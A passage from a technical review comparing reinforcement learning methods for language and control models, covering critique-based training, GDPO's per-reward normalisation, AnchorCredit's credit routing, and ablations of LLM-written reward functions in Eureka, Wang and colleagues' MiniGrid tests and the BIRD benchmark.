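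Song and colleagues' second method trains the model to predict the critique, word by word, from the question and its own answer. This objective is added to the usual reward, so the model can learn even when every answer in a group fails. Learning from reward alone is slow when success is rare. They show that at a success rate of ε, the model needs on the order of 1/ε answers to estimate even one component of the update reliably. That would be about a thousand answers on their Binary Matrix puzzle, where the untrained model succeeded 0.1% of the time. They also prove, for an idealised model early in training, that predicting critiques changes the network in ways that learning from rare successes barely does, but they don't prove that these changes raise the reward.

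The learner in their experiments had 8 billion parameters and the critic had 235 billion. The table gives scores only for first answers, written without a critique. LitBench is a creative writing test scored from 1 to 10, and the other figures are shares of correct answers. The mathematics figures come from models trained on the DeepMath problem set.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, first answer only | GRPO, both answers | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
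|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME24 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and much smaller in mathematics. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the lead there over GRPO with both answers equals about a quarter of a question. On Binary Matrix, plain GRPO trained on both answers raised first-answer accuracy from 0.125 to 0.950, an exception to the claim that it can't use critiques to improve first answers.

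Song and colleagues tested whether the wording of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with one sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both tasks they tried. The model still had a second attempt and knew whether its first had failed, so the rest of the critique must have helped.

The critiques may sometimes have helped by giving away the solution. In a published Shortest Path example, the model wrongly answered that no route through a grid existed, and the critique listed every square on the correct route. In a mathematics example, the critique supplied the correct total. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying the critic, a model about 30 times larger than the learner. Song and colleagues did not include a baseline trained directly on the critic's own answers, which would show how much of the gain comes from copying.

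### Whether the critiques separate reward components

Song and colleagues use critiques that describe errors but don't separate reward components. They prompt the critic to identify mistakes, give hints and judge the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt lists no components, and each answer receives a single numerical reward.

The mathematics example comes closest to separating credit for method from credit for arithmetic. The problem was to maximise a sum of cubes, and the critic approved the learner's method but blamed its addition. The training calculation can't use that distinction, because it gives every token in the revised answer the same advantage. The critic's diagnosis was also incomplete, since it mentioned only a faulty sum. The learner had added 54,872 and 1,969 wrongly, then added 1,969 a second time, and finally given a different number from the one it had calculated.

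Another drawback of giving every token the same advantage is that self-distillation makes unhelpful steps more likely along with the correct answer. In a Knights and Knaves example, the revised answer fits every character's statement, but many of its 14 steps name a technique, such as a truth table, without carrying it out.

### How a total hides its components

Suppose a model writes two answers to a question, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for using the right format. The table compares two ways of calculating the advantages. GRPO adds the points and then normalises the totals, while the alternative normalises each reward and then adds the results.

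| Answer 1 (correct, format) | Answer 2 (correct, format) | Totals | Add first | Normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When GRPO compares two answers by their total reward, an answer that is better on both rewards gets no more credit than one that is better on only one. With totals of 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. With totals of 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the same advantages. Normalising each reward before adding them gives ±1 for each reward that differs, so an answer that is better on both gets +2 and the other gets −2.

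This example comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which gives the values as ±0.71 and ±1.41 because it uses the sample formula for the standard deviation. *GDPO* proposes normalising each reward before taking the weighted sum, then normalising that sum over the whole training batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves generally that GRPO can't distinguish two answers with the same weighted total, whatever mix of rewards produced it.

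GDPO still reduces each answer to one number, so it can hide components too. In the last row of the table, one answer is correct and the other is well formatted, and both methods give zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in a similar case with three answers, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. Each reward's normalised values are non-zero, but the two sets are opposites, so they cancel when the rewards have equal weight.

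Before the final batch step, GDPO's advantage for an answer is

A = Σₖ (wₖ / σₖ)(rₖ − μₖ)

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of reward k within the group. GDPO therefore still uses a weighted sum, but it recalculates the weights for every group and gives less weight to rewards that vary more. This deals with differences in scale. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' tool-calling task, for example, the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning music into programs, gives the same reason for using GDPO: a component with high variance can otherwise dominate, whatever weight the designer intended. Eureka leaves this kind of rescaling to GPT-4, between training runs.

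The rescaling also gives rare successes extra weight. In a group of 16 answers, a point that half the answers earn is worth +1 to each of them, but a point that only one answer earns is worth about +3.9. This is useful if the point is for solving a hard problem, but less useful if it is for something minor, such as brevity.

### Results for GDPO

On tool calling, Liu, Dong and colleagues averaged five training runs for each method. GDPO raised the smaller model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would distinguish totals of 1 and 2 in the example above, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

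In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over length | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
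| | Over length | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over length | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO for all three models, but none became more accurate than before training. The models learned to write much shorter answers, and they lost less accuracy in the process with GDPO than with GRPO. Across the three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO had fewer over-length answers in all 15 comparisons but higher accuracy in ten, which doesn't quite support Liu, Dong and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO.

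Changing the reward helped about as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO. Brevity is easier to learn than correctness, so both algorithms maximised the length reward first, and cutting its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Liu, Dong and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. For the 7B model, this raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, although more answers exceeded the length limit. The reward designers made this change because they saw the length reward crowding out the correctness reward, and it still helped with GDPO's normalisation.

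Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) tested separate normalisation on a small model with everything else held fixed. Accuracy reached a peak and stayed there, whereas with a simple combination of the rewards it peaked early and drifted down. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four GDPO variants, none of which beat a baseline with a single combined reward. One of the four crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the method. But the paper's explanation, that normalising every reward dilutes the signal for correctness, fits the formula above. It recommends making secondary rewards depend on a correct answer, which is the same as Liu, Dong and colleagues' edit.

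### Sending each reward to the relevant sentences

GDPO calculates a better score for an answer but still applies that score to every token. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, argues that a policy trained this way can't distinguish which turns of a conversation led to success. The same problem arises within a single answer.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorCredit*, train a model to read a product's picture and description, write out its reasoning, and then state the packaged weight, the dimensions and whether the product can be folded. A program scores these three components separately. Suppose the model gets foldability right but the other two badly wrong. Under GRPO the whole answer has a negative advantage, so training discourages the correct reasoning about foldability as well. AnchorCredit tries to prevent this in five steps:

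1. Score. Normalise each component's reward separately within the group, which gives each component its own advantage.
2. Anchor. Find the tokens that state each final value, and give them the advantage of their own component.
3. Match. Measure the attention from each value's tokens back to each sentence of the reasoning. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that set how strongly it draws on each earlier token. Convert them, for each sentence, into shares for the three components that add up to 1.
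4. Gate. Sort the shares and find the largest gap between neighbours. If the gap times the number of components is at least 0.5, keep the components above it whose share is greater than an equal split. Otherwise, give the sentence the ordinary advantage for the whole answer.
5. Combine. If a sentence has several components left, average their advantages. If some are positive and some negative, use the one with the largest share.

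For example, a sentence with shares of 0.6 for weight, 0.3 for dimensions and 0.1 for foldability has a largest gap of 0.3. Three times this is 0.9, so the sentence gets the advantage for weight alone. With shares of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, three times the largest gap is only 0.21, so the sentence gets the whole answer's advantage.

Li, Xie and colleagues compared versions that assign component credit to different parts of the output. Errors in the table are total absolute errors as a percentage of the total true values. The foldability score, F1, combines precision and recall, and higher is better.

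| Component credit assigned to | Weight error | Dimension error | Foldability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 30.86 ± 0.30 | 22.48 ± 0.76 | 89.55 ± 0.89 |
| Output values only | 30.80 ± 1.12 | 21.88 ± 0.09 | 89.39 ± 0.57 |
| Reasoning only | 25.27 ± 0.72 | 19.90 ± 0.29 | 92.54 ± 0.53 |
| Both | 25.12 ± 0.34 | 19.68 ± 0.06 | 91.31 ± 0.42 |

Correcting the credit for the final values barely changed the weight error, while correcting it for the reasoning reduced the error by nearly a fifth. This makes sense if the weight is largely determined by the time the model writes it down.

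GDPO alone, which does no routing, reached a weight error of 26.23, and adding AnchorCredit lowered this to 25.02. So on this task, separate normalisation could account for most of the improvement over GRPO. On a second task, estimating nutrients from photographs of food, GDPO did worse than GRPO, with an average error of 38.72 against 35.02. GRPO with AnchorCredit reached 33.05, so the routing seems to have a benefit of its own.

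The small ± figures understate the uncertainty in the table's comparison. Each row describes one trained model, and the ± figures measure only how much the results vary when that model writes its answers again. Over three training runs, the average weight error was 28.35 for GRPO and 26.10 for AnchorCredit. If those averages include the runs in the table, the other two runs averaged about 27.1 and 26.6 respectively, a gap of only half a point. GRPO probably had an unlucky run in the main comparison. The foldability gain held up better, at about 1.7 points in the other two runs. Li, Xie and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the versions that assign credit only to values or only to reasoning, so the difference between them needs replication.

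Results on other models and tasks were mostly favourable. In a dialogue task, AnchorCredit raised the main accuracy measure from 75.3% to 81.3%. With Gemma3-4B, a model from another family, the weight error rose slightly, from 51.53 to 52.25. The dimension error fell by more than half, but it varied widely.

Attention is only an estimate of which sentences matter to a value. To check it, Li, Xie and colleagues had another language model label each sentence with the components it concerned. On answers from the untrained model, AnchorCredit's matches scored 76.5 against these labels, compared with 61.1 for keyword matching. This supports the matching by topic, but a sentence can be about weight without having determined the weight the model gave.

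### What numbers and text can each convey

AnchorCredit needs a program that can score each component separately, so here every training product must have a known weight, dimensions and foldability label. It also needs a fixed output format so that the program can find each value. GDPO needs the separate scores but not the format. An essay has no separate scores or fixed format unless someone first divides its quality into parts that can be scored.

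With text feedback, nobody has to define the components beforehand, and a critic can mention a fault that nobody anticipated, provided it can recognise the fault. Song and colleagues' critic is given the problem and the learner's solution but no reference answer, so its critique can be wrong. The reward for the revised answer limits the harm from a wrong critique. Critique prediction lacks this check, because it trains the model to reproduce the critique whether or not it is true.

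The two also differ in what they can express. Suppose a listing gives the weight of one mug, but the product is a box of six. If the model reports the weight of one mug, AnchorCredit can make the sentence with that mistake less likely, and the model then has to find the right reading by trying other answers. A critic's feedback can include the fact that the box holds six mugs, so the next answer may be correct. But a critic that misses the word "six" will approve the mistake, whereas a program that has the measured weight will detect it every time.

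Numerical methods also depend on differences in reward within a group. If every answer earns zero for weight, the normalised weight rewards are all zero. Neither GDPO nor AnchorCredit then provides a training signal for weight from that group, but a critique can still explain why the answers failed.

RTT, a baseline used by Li, Xie and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It starts from written criteria and uses a separately trained model to estimate how relevant each token is to each criterion. For the product task, this required labelled examples from 608 answers. RTT's weight error was 29.87, only slightly better than GRPO's. Although its criteria are in words, the policy receives only a number for each token, so RTT can't convey how to correct a mistake either.

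## Does component feedback add more than retries, search and general advice?

When Eureka gives its language model a component record, the model also gets another attempt at the reward and general advice on writing one, and a program keeps the best of 16 replies. The extra attempts, advice and selection might explain all of the improvement. The 28.6% drop that Ma and colleagues measured doesn't rule this out, because they apparently removed more than the component values.

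Retries can substantially raise the success rate without component feedback. Suppose 58% of the rewards that a model writes for a task work perfectly and the rest fail completely. If the model writes three, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.42³, or about 93%, and a short trial run can identify it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, on a task where single attempts averaged 58.3% success. The best of three averaged 92.3%, although nobody had diagnosed a fault in any of them.

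### Revising a reward without component values

Wang and colleagues wanted to show that diagnosis helps, and their experiments are useful here because the language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never receives the value of any individual component. Most of the tests use MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which an agent moves around a small grid and sees only part of it. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor is a similar puzzle set along a corridor. The environment rewards the agent only for completing the task, and the language model writes code that adds bonuses along the way.

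1. Write. The model writes a reward from a description of the task.
2. Probe. PPO trains a policy for 500 episodes. If it succeeds at least 95% of the time, revision stops.
3. Diagnose. A program compares the success rate and the mean total reward with fixed thresholds and writes warnings.
4. Revise. The model receives its old code, the number of episodes, the success rate, the mean reward, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes. It can revise the reward up to three times.
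5. Train. PPO trains a new policy from scratch for 3,000 episodes under the final reward.

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, with a gain of less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes |

The plateau warning can never appear in these experiments, because the probes last only 500 episodes.

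When the total reward is high but the agent rarely succeeds, some component is rewarding the wrong behaviour. The model then has to find that component by reading the code, which is sometimes easy. One generated reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. An episode with more than 25 forward steps exceeds the 0.5 threshold, and it is clear from the code which term adds reward on every step.

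The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten seeds. Each seed has a different reward, except in the columns for no bonuses and for a person's reward.

| Task | No bonuses | One attempt | With revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
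| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision beat a single attempt on all five of these tasks, but on LavaGap and FourRooms the agent did better with no bonuses.

The KeyCorridor result is probably too high. Wang and colleagues ran the same method with its default settings in five smaller experiments of three to five seeds each, averaging 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. The mean weighted by number of seeds is about 50%. The corresponding DoorKey averages were all between 93% and 100%, so the DoorKey result is much more reliable.

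### Advice does much of the work

To find out which part of the feedback mattered, Wang and colleagues removed the warnings and the list of common mistakes. The model still received its old code and the two numbers, with a request to improve the reward. In another version, they removed only the warnings. They also tested two approaches that never revise a reward. One trains a single attempt for 4,500 episodes, the most the full method can use, and the other chooses the best of three attempts after short probes.

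| Version | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One attempt, longer training | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, retrying with only the numbers gave about the same result as using no bonuses. This is evidence against the simplest sceptical claim, that any second attempt would be enough. But the fixed list, which doesn't depend on what happened in training, recovered most of the loss on that task.

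The list has three items: advice against bonuses given on every step, the meanings of two action numbers, and a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small and that the reward should track the agent's position. The second item is a fact about the environment rather than advice on reward design. Wang and colleagues found that misreading the environment's interface was one of the two most common faults in first attempts, so part of the gain may come from correcting that misreading.

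The warnings themselves may have added little. On DoorKey they raised the average by 10.0 points, but 9.9 of those points came from one seed, which reached 1% without warnings and 100% with them. On KeyCorridor the 16-point difference is smaller than the differences between reruns of the full method. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero.

In the one revision that Wang and colleagues print step by step, the model improved a DoorKey reward without warnings. The first reward gave the agent 0.01 per step while it held the key, so holding it for 25 steps was worth as much as opening the door. The success rate rose from 29% to 67% and then 78% over three probes, and the final policy reached 99%. All three probe rates are too high to trigger the reward hacking or weak shaping warnings. The model's first revision removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for progress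 across the grid, both of which the fixed list recommends.

They also switched off the warnings one at a time, with three seeds per version. Without the plateau warning, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%, even though this warning could not have appeared in either version. Differences of that size on KeyCorridor can therefore be due to chance. Without the weak shaping warning, success on DoorKey fell from 93% to 64%, and one failed seed would be enough to explain that drop.

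### When every attempt gets the same advice

Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test, with three language models on two tasks, in which each model got good advice from the start. The new prompt described all the actions and observations and told the model to avoid giving the same bonus repeatedly, follow the interface and make its bonuses large enough to matter. For each seed, they used PPO to train one policy on the model's first reward and another on the revised version of that reward. The model used the success rate, the mean reward and the warnings only when revising the reward.

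| Model | Task | First attempt | After revision | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
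| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

Better instructions seem to have raised Haiku's first-attempt scores by about 21 points on both tasks, compared with the main experiment. The model had no information from training in either case.

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, which is needed because running more tests makes a lucky result more likely. This is weaker evidence against revision than it sounds. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four seeds and left the other six unchanged. Four differences would all point the same way by chance 2 times in 16, or 0.125, and the correction multiplies this by six to give the reported value of 0.75. With six ties, the result could not have been significant however much the other four seeds improved.

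Revision raised the average in five of the six cases, by about 8 points overall. The benefit could well be real, but the results vary too much to establish it with ten seeds. On DoorKey, DeepSeek V4 Pro also had almost no room to improve.

Wang and colleagues then compared revision with a small search that used the same advice, four calls to Haiku and 4,500 training episodes. The model wrote two rewards, a program kept the better one after short probes, and the model revised it twice using the numbers but no warnings. PPO also probed these revisions, then trained in full with the best reward. On DoorKey, the search averaged 98.4% and revision with warnings averaged 94.6%. On KeyCorridor, the averages were 61.7% and 46.5%. Neither difference is significant, but there is no sign that the warnings helped more than a wider choice of rewards.

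### Why selection works so well on DoorKey

Selection works best when rewards differ greatly in quality and a single training run is enough to tell which are good. Wang and colleagues measured both conditions by splitting the variance of the policy's performance J into two parts:

Var(J) = Var_f( E[J | f] ) + E_f( Var[J | f] )

Here f is the reward function. The first part is how much the average result differs between reward functions, and the second is how much results vary between training runs with the same reward function.

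On DoorKey they first trained ten policies under a single reward, and the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.3 points. They then fixed the training seed and used ten different rewards, which gave a standard deviation of 47.5 points. The first figure depends on which reward they happened to fix, so they also trained five rewards with the same five seeds each, in all 25 combinations. From that grid they estimated the variance due to the reward as

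σ²_reward = (MS_reward − MS_error) / 5

where MS_reward is five times the variance of the rewards' average scores, and MS_error is the variation that neither the reward nor the seed explains alone. The training seed's variance has a similar formula.

| Task | Due to the reward | Due to the training seed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
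| Reacher (a robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The interval for DoorKey's 96% runs from 66% to 100%. The other estimates are much less certain. For example, the reward's share on KeyCorridor could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that revision is most useful where the choice of reward explains most of the variance. The same figures support selection equally well. When single attempts average 58% with a standard deviation of 47 points, nearly every reward either works or fails, so a designer can discard the failures instead of revising them. On Hopper, one training run is much weaker evidence of a reward's quality, so the best-scoring of several rewards is more likely to have been lucky.

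### Six methods under the same conditions

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* studies a similar question in robotics, using software called BIRD. Each method in BIRD is a short configuration file, and methods that share a step also share the code for it. For example, two methods that keep the highest-scoring reward break ties the same way. BIRD includes 14 published methods and more than 300 settings.

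The comparison covers six methods on 21 tasks from four benchmarks: Meta-World (a robot arm), MuJoCo (mostly simple simulated bodies), Assistax (robots that help a person) and HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 writes every reward. All six methods use the same learning algorithm on a given benchmark, and five of them train 40 policies per search. CARD, which uses one new reward per round, trains only four policies per search and runs on two of the benchmarks.

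REvolve did best everywhere except on HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards and creates new rewards by editing one or combining two. No other method consistently beat its rivals. CARD did worse than the others, but the gap was smaller than expected given that it had a tenth of their budget.

REvolve, Eureka, RF-Agent, R\* and CARD all give the designer statistics on individual components. BIRD's version of RDA gives the designer a score and a written critique instead. The results were often similar, so component statistics evidently don't produce a large, uniform advantage. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of these statistics, because RDA also judges policies from images and starts each training run from the best earlier policy.

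### Thirty changes, one at a time

The ablations come closer to isolating the effect of component feedback. The experimenters used Eureka, RDA and CARD as baselines and switched on 30 design choices, most of them one setting at a time. They ran nine tasks, six from Meta-World and three from MuJoCo, with five seeds for each combination. To compare tasks with different scales, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the baseline scores on that task. If baseline scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a choice raises the average score by 0.1, its effect is 0.5.

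Only four of the 30 choices clearly helped:

- testing the checkpoint at which the policy earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one;
- giving the designer feedback in summarised form;
- ranking rewards by success at the task;
- including four turns of history in the prompt.

The appendix describes summarised feedback only as evaluation feedback "in summarized form", without specifying whether the summary includes component values. This result could therefore mean that a summary of the component record helps, or that the designer does better with fewer numbers of any kind.

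Two of the 30 choices in the list specifically concern component statistics. One adds feedback on individual components and changes nothing else. The other requires the reward code to output its components and also feeds their values back. Neither clearly helped. The four successes are all at the top of their stages, which suggests that each stage lists its choices from most to least helpful. If so, the two component choices had the weakest results in their stages, since both come last.

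This is the best available evidence that component feedback adds little, but it has several weaknesses. The published methods had already reached their ceiling on three of the six Meta-World tasks (reaching, opening a window and closing one), so no choice could improve results much there. None of the nine tasks involves a robot hand or humanoid, and Ma and colleagues found that removing the fuller feedback did the most harm on robots of that kind. The description of the component choices also doesn't specify which baselines entered each comparison. This matters because Eureka and CARD normally include component statistics, while RDA in BIRD does not.

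The four-turn history lets the designer compare records from before and after an edit, which Eureka's usual prompt does not allow. But the history also includes old code and scores, so its benefit may have nothing to do with components.

General advice helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but in BIRD a set of reward-writing tips was one of the 26 choices with no clear benefit. The tips may have given Opus 5 no new information, whereas Haiku 4.5 needed its prompt to explain what the action numbers meant. How much advice helps probably depends on what the model would otherwise get wrong, and the same may be true of a component record.

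### Small edits and large batches

According to the benchmark, later rounds of a search mainly tune coefficients and bring diminishing returns. A component record should be well suited to this tuning because it shows the size of each term, but the gains are still small.

The experimenters used EPIC distance to measure how much the rewards changed. It compares two rewards after removing any potential-based bonus, and is 0 when they lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Each method's average distance rose over five rounds, by no more than 0.06. The distance rose significantly in ten of 40 combinations of method and task, and fell significantly in one.

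These figures are consistent with small revisions but don't prove that the revisions were small, since a reward can change a great deal and stay equally far from the reference that the benchmark's designers wrote. Distance from the reference also had almost no relation to the task score, so later rounds can produce better policies without bringing the reward any closer to the reference.

Another experiment varied how Eureka split a fixed number of candidate rewards across rounds on the ten Meta-World tasks. At one extreme, it wrote them all in a single round, with no feedback. With 16 candidates, a single round did worst on three harder tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. The split made no clear difference on the other seven. Feedback therefore seems to help when the task is hard and there are few candidates.

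With 80 candidates, the advantage almost disappeared. Ten rounds of eight and one round of 80 both beat five rounds of 16 by about 0.01 in success rate. On the three hardest tasks, they led by 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, with wide intervals. Writing 80 rewards without feedback was therefore about as good as using ten rounds of feedback, at least on tasks where many rewards work.

Ma and colleagues had found the opposite with fewer rewards. When GPT-4 wrote 32 rewards at once, the average result was worse than when Eureka wrote the same number over two rounds, on both the Isaac tasks and the two-handed ones. The two-handed tasks are harder than most of Meta-World, and the older model probably wrote fewer good rewards at the first attempt. In all these experiments, though, the model receives the best earlier reward and its score in the second round, along with the component record. It might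 do just as well without that record, by varying a reward that has already scored well.

### Simple recipes

BIRD also searched for a better method by trial and error. Starting from RDA, it tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one beat RDA by 0.21 on the benchmark score. This method, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA. The designer writes down the idea behind a reward before coding it. Testing uses the checkpoint with the highest return under the policy's own reward. The VLM that judges the policy gives a continuous score twice, and it also receives measurements of the simulator's state. A new reward replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

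ERA-S is identical to ERA-U except that it ranks rewards by the benchmark's reference reward (on Meta-World, the success signal) instead of the VLM's score. In a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. Both kept their places when the ranking excluded every task used during development, so the result isn't just luck from trying 24 configurations.

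None of the five additions gives the designer component values, and RDA's feedback in BIRD doesn't include them either. A method can evidently do very well without a component record. It might do even better with one, but nobody has reported adding one to ERA-S. The measurements of the simulator's state may partly make up for the missing record, since they give the judge information that the images can't show.

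### What each ablation removes

The table sets these experiments beside the one in which Liu and colleagues removed MLREF's written reflections.

| Experiment | What changes | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, scores only | Removes component values, and apparently episode lengths and reading rules | The full feedback helped GPT-4, but any part of it could be responsible |
| Eureka, 32 first attempts | Removes the second round | Revising the best reward beat writing more first attempts |
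| MLREF, no reflection | Removes written analysis and keeps the training record | Analysing the record in words helped |
| Wang and colleagues, numbers only | Removes the warnings and the fixed list | The two together helped; component values were never present |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed list | Removes only the warnings | The list did much of the work, and any gain from warnings is uncertain |
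| Wang and colleagues, same advice | Removes all training feedback and revision | The gain from revision is uncertain |
| Wang and colleagues, small search | Replaces warnings with selection | Selection did about as well |
| BIRD, summarised feedback | Changes the form of the feedback | Summaries helped, with unspecified contents |
| BIRD, component feedback | Adds feedback on individual components | No clear benefit on nine mostly simple tasks |

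Most of these experiments remove either more than the component record or something else entirely. BIRD's test of component feedback is the exception, but each search generates its own rewards from the start, so one version may get better first attempts by chance, and that difference then carries through later rounds.

### The missing experiment

A cleaner test would begin with rewards that a model has already written and the policies trained on them. For each reward, the experimenter would prepare two prompts with the same code, task scores, episode lengths and general advice, and add the component record to only one. The same model would write the same number of revisions from each prompt, and the same algorithm would train a policy on every revision. Wang and colleagues' test with matched prompts already has much of this structure, because both versions start from the same reward and use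 the same seed.

In both versions, the code must output its components, because this requirement could itself change how the model writes a reward. Two of Eureka's three reading rules refer to component values, so a model without the record can't apply them. A third prompt could keep the rules and include a record from a different training run. If revisions improved just as much with the wrong record, the improvement would have to come from the rules or from a general prompt to reconsider each term.

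The experimenter should report the average quality of the revisions as well as the best one, because reporting only the best can hide a large effect. For example, if one model writes a good revision half the time and another does so a quarter of the time, both will nearly always produce at least one good revision in 16 attempts (about 99% of the time even for the weaker model).

The test would also need far more than ten rewards per version. In Wang and colleagues' KeyCorridor results, the standard deviation between seeds is often about 40 points. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ requires about 16σ²/δ² independent results per version, where σ is the standard deviation. Detecting a 15-point difference would therefore require 16 × 40² / 15², or about 114, results per version. Two versions would take about 230 training runs per task, fewer than the 400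 that Ma and colleagues used for each task in Eureka.

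## Can component records show which part caused the result?

A component record comes from one training run in which every component was present. It shows how each component's value changed while the policy improved, but not what the policy would have learned without a given component. A designer needs that comparison to tell whether the component caused the improvement. Reading the log provides only observations, so testing for cause requires an intervention, such as removing or reweighting the component and training again.

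The two can give different answers because the learning algorithm raises the sum of the components, not each one separately. A component that contributed nothing may rise with the others as the policy improves. Another may fall because a different component is working, as when a robot that learns to move faster uses more energy. A component can also take a long time to affect the task score. One that keeps a robot on its feet early in training may improve the score only once the robot can walk. MLREF's correlation formula allows for delays of up to ten steps, but the training runs in its search last 3,000 epochs.

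### A walking robot

Suppose a two-legged robot has to walk to a line a few metres away, and an episode ends early if it falls. The task score is the share of episodes in which it reaches the line. The reward has five components, each with a weight of 1: forward speed, a straight torso ("posture"), a bonus of 1 for every step on which the robot is upright, a penalty for effort, and a penalty for knocking its legs together.

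The table gives invented average values per step for each reward component. The last column shows the final task score if the designer removes that component and trains a new policy from scratch.

| | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Correlation with score | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Posture | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
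| Upright bonus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.00 |
| Effort penalty | −0.60 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.40 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Leg penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.20 |
| Episode length | 40 | 150 | 300 | 420 | 460 | | |
| Task score | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | | |

This robot learns to walk without any reward for posture, and walking better makes it straighten its torso. Without the speed term, it gets the most reward by standing still. Speed and posture still look equally useful in the record.

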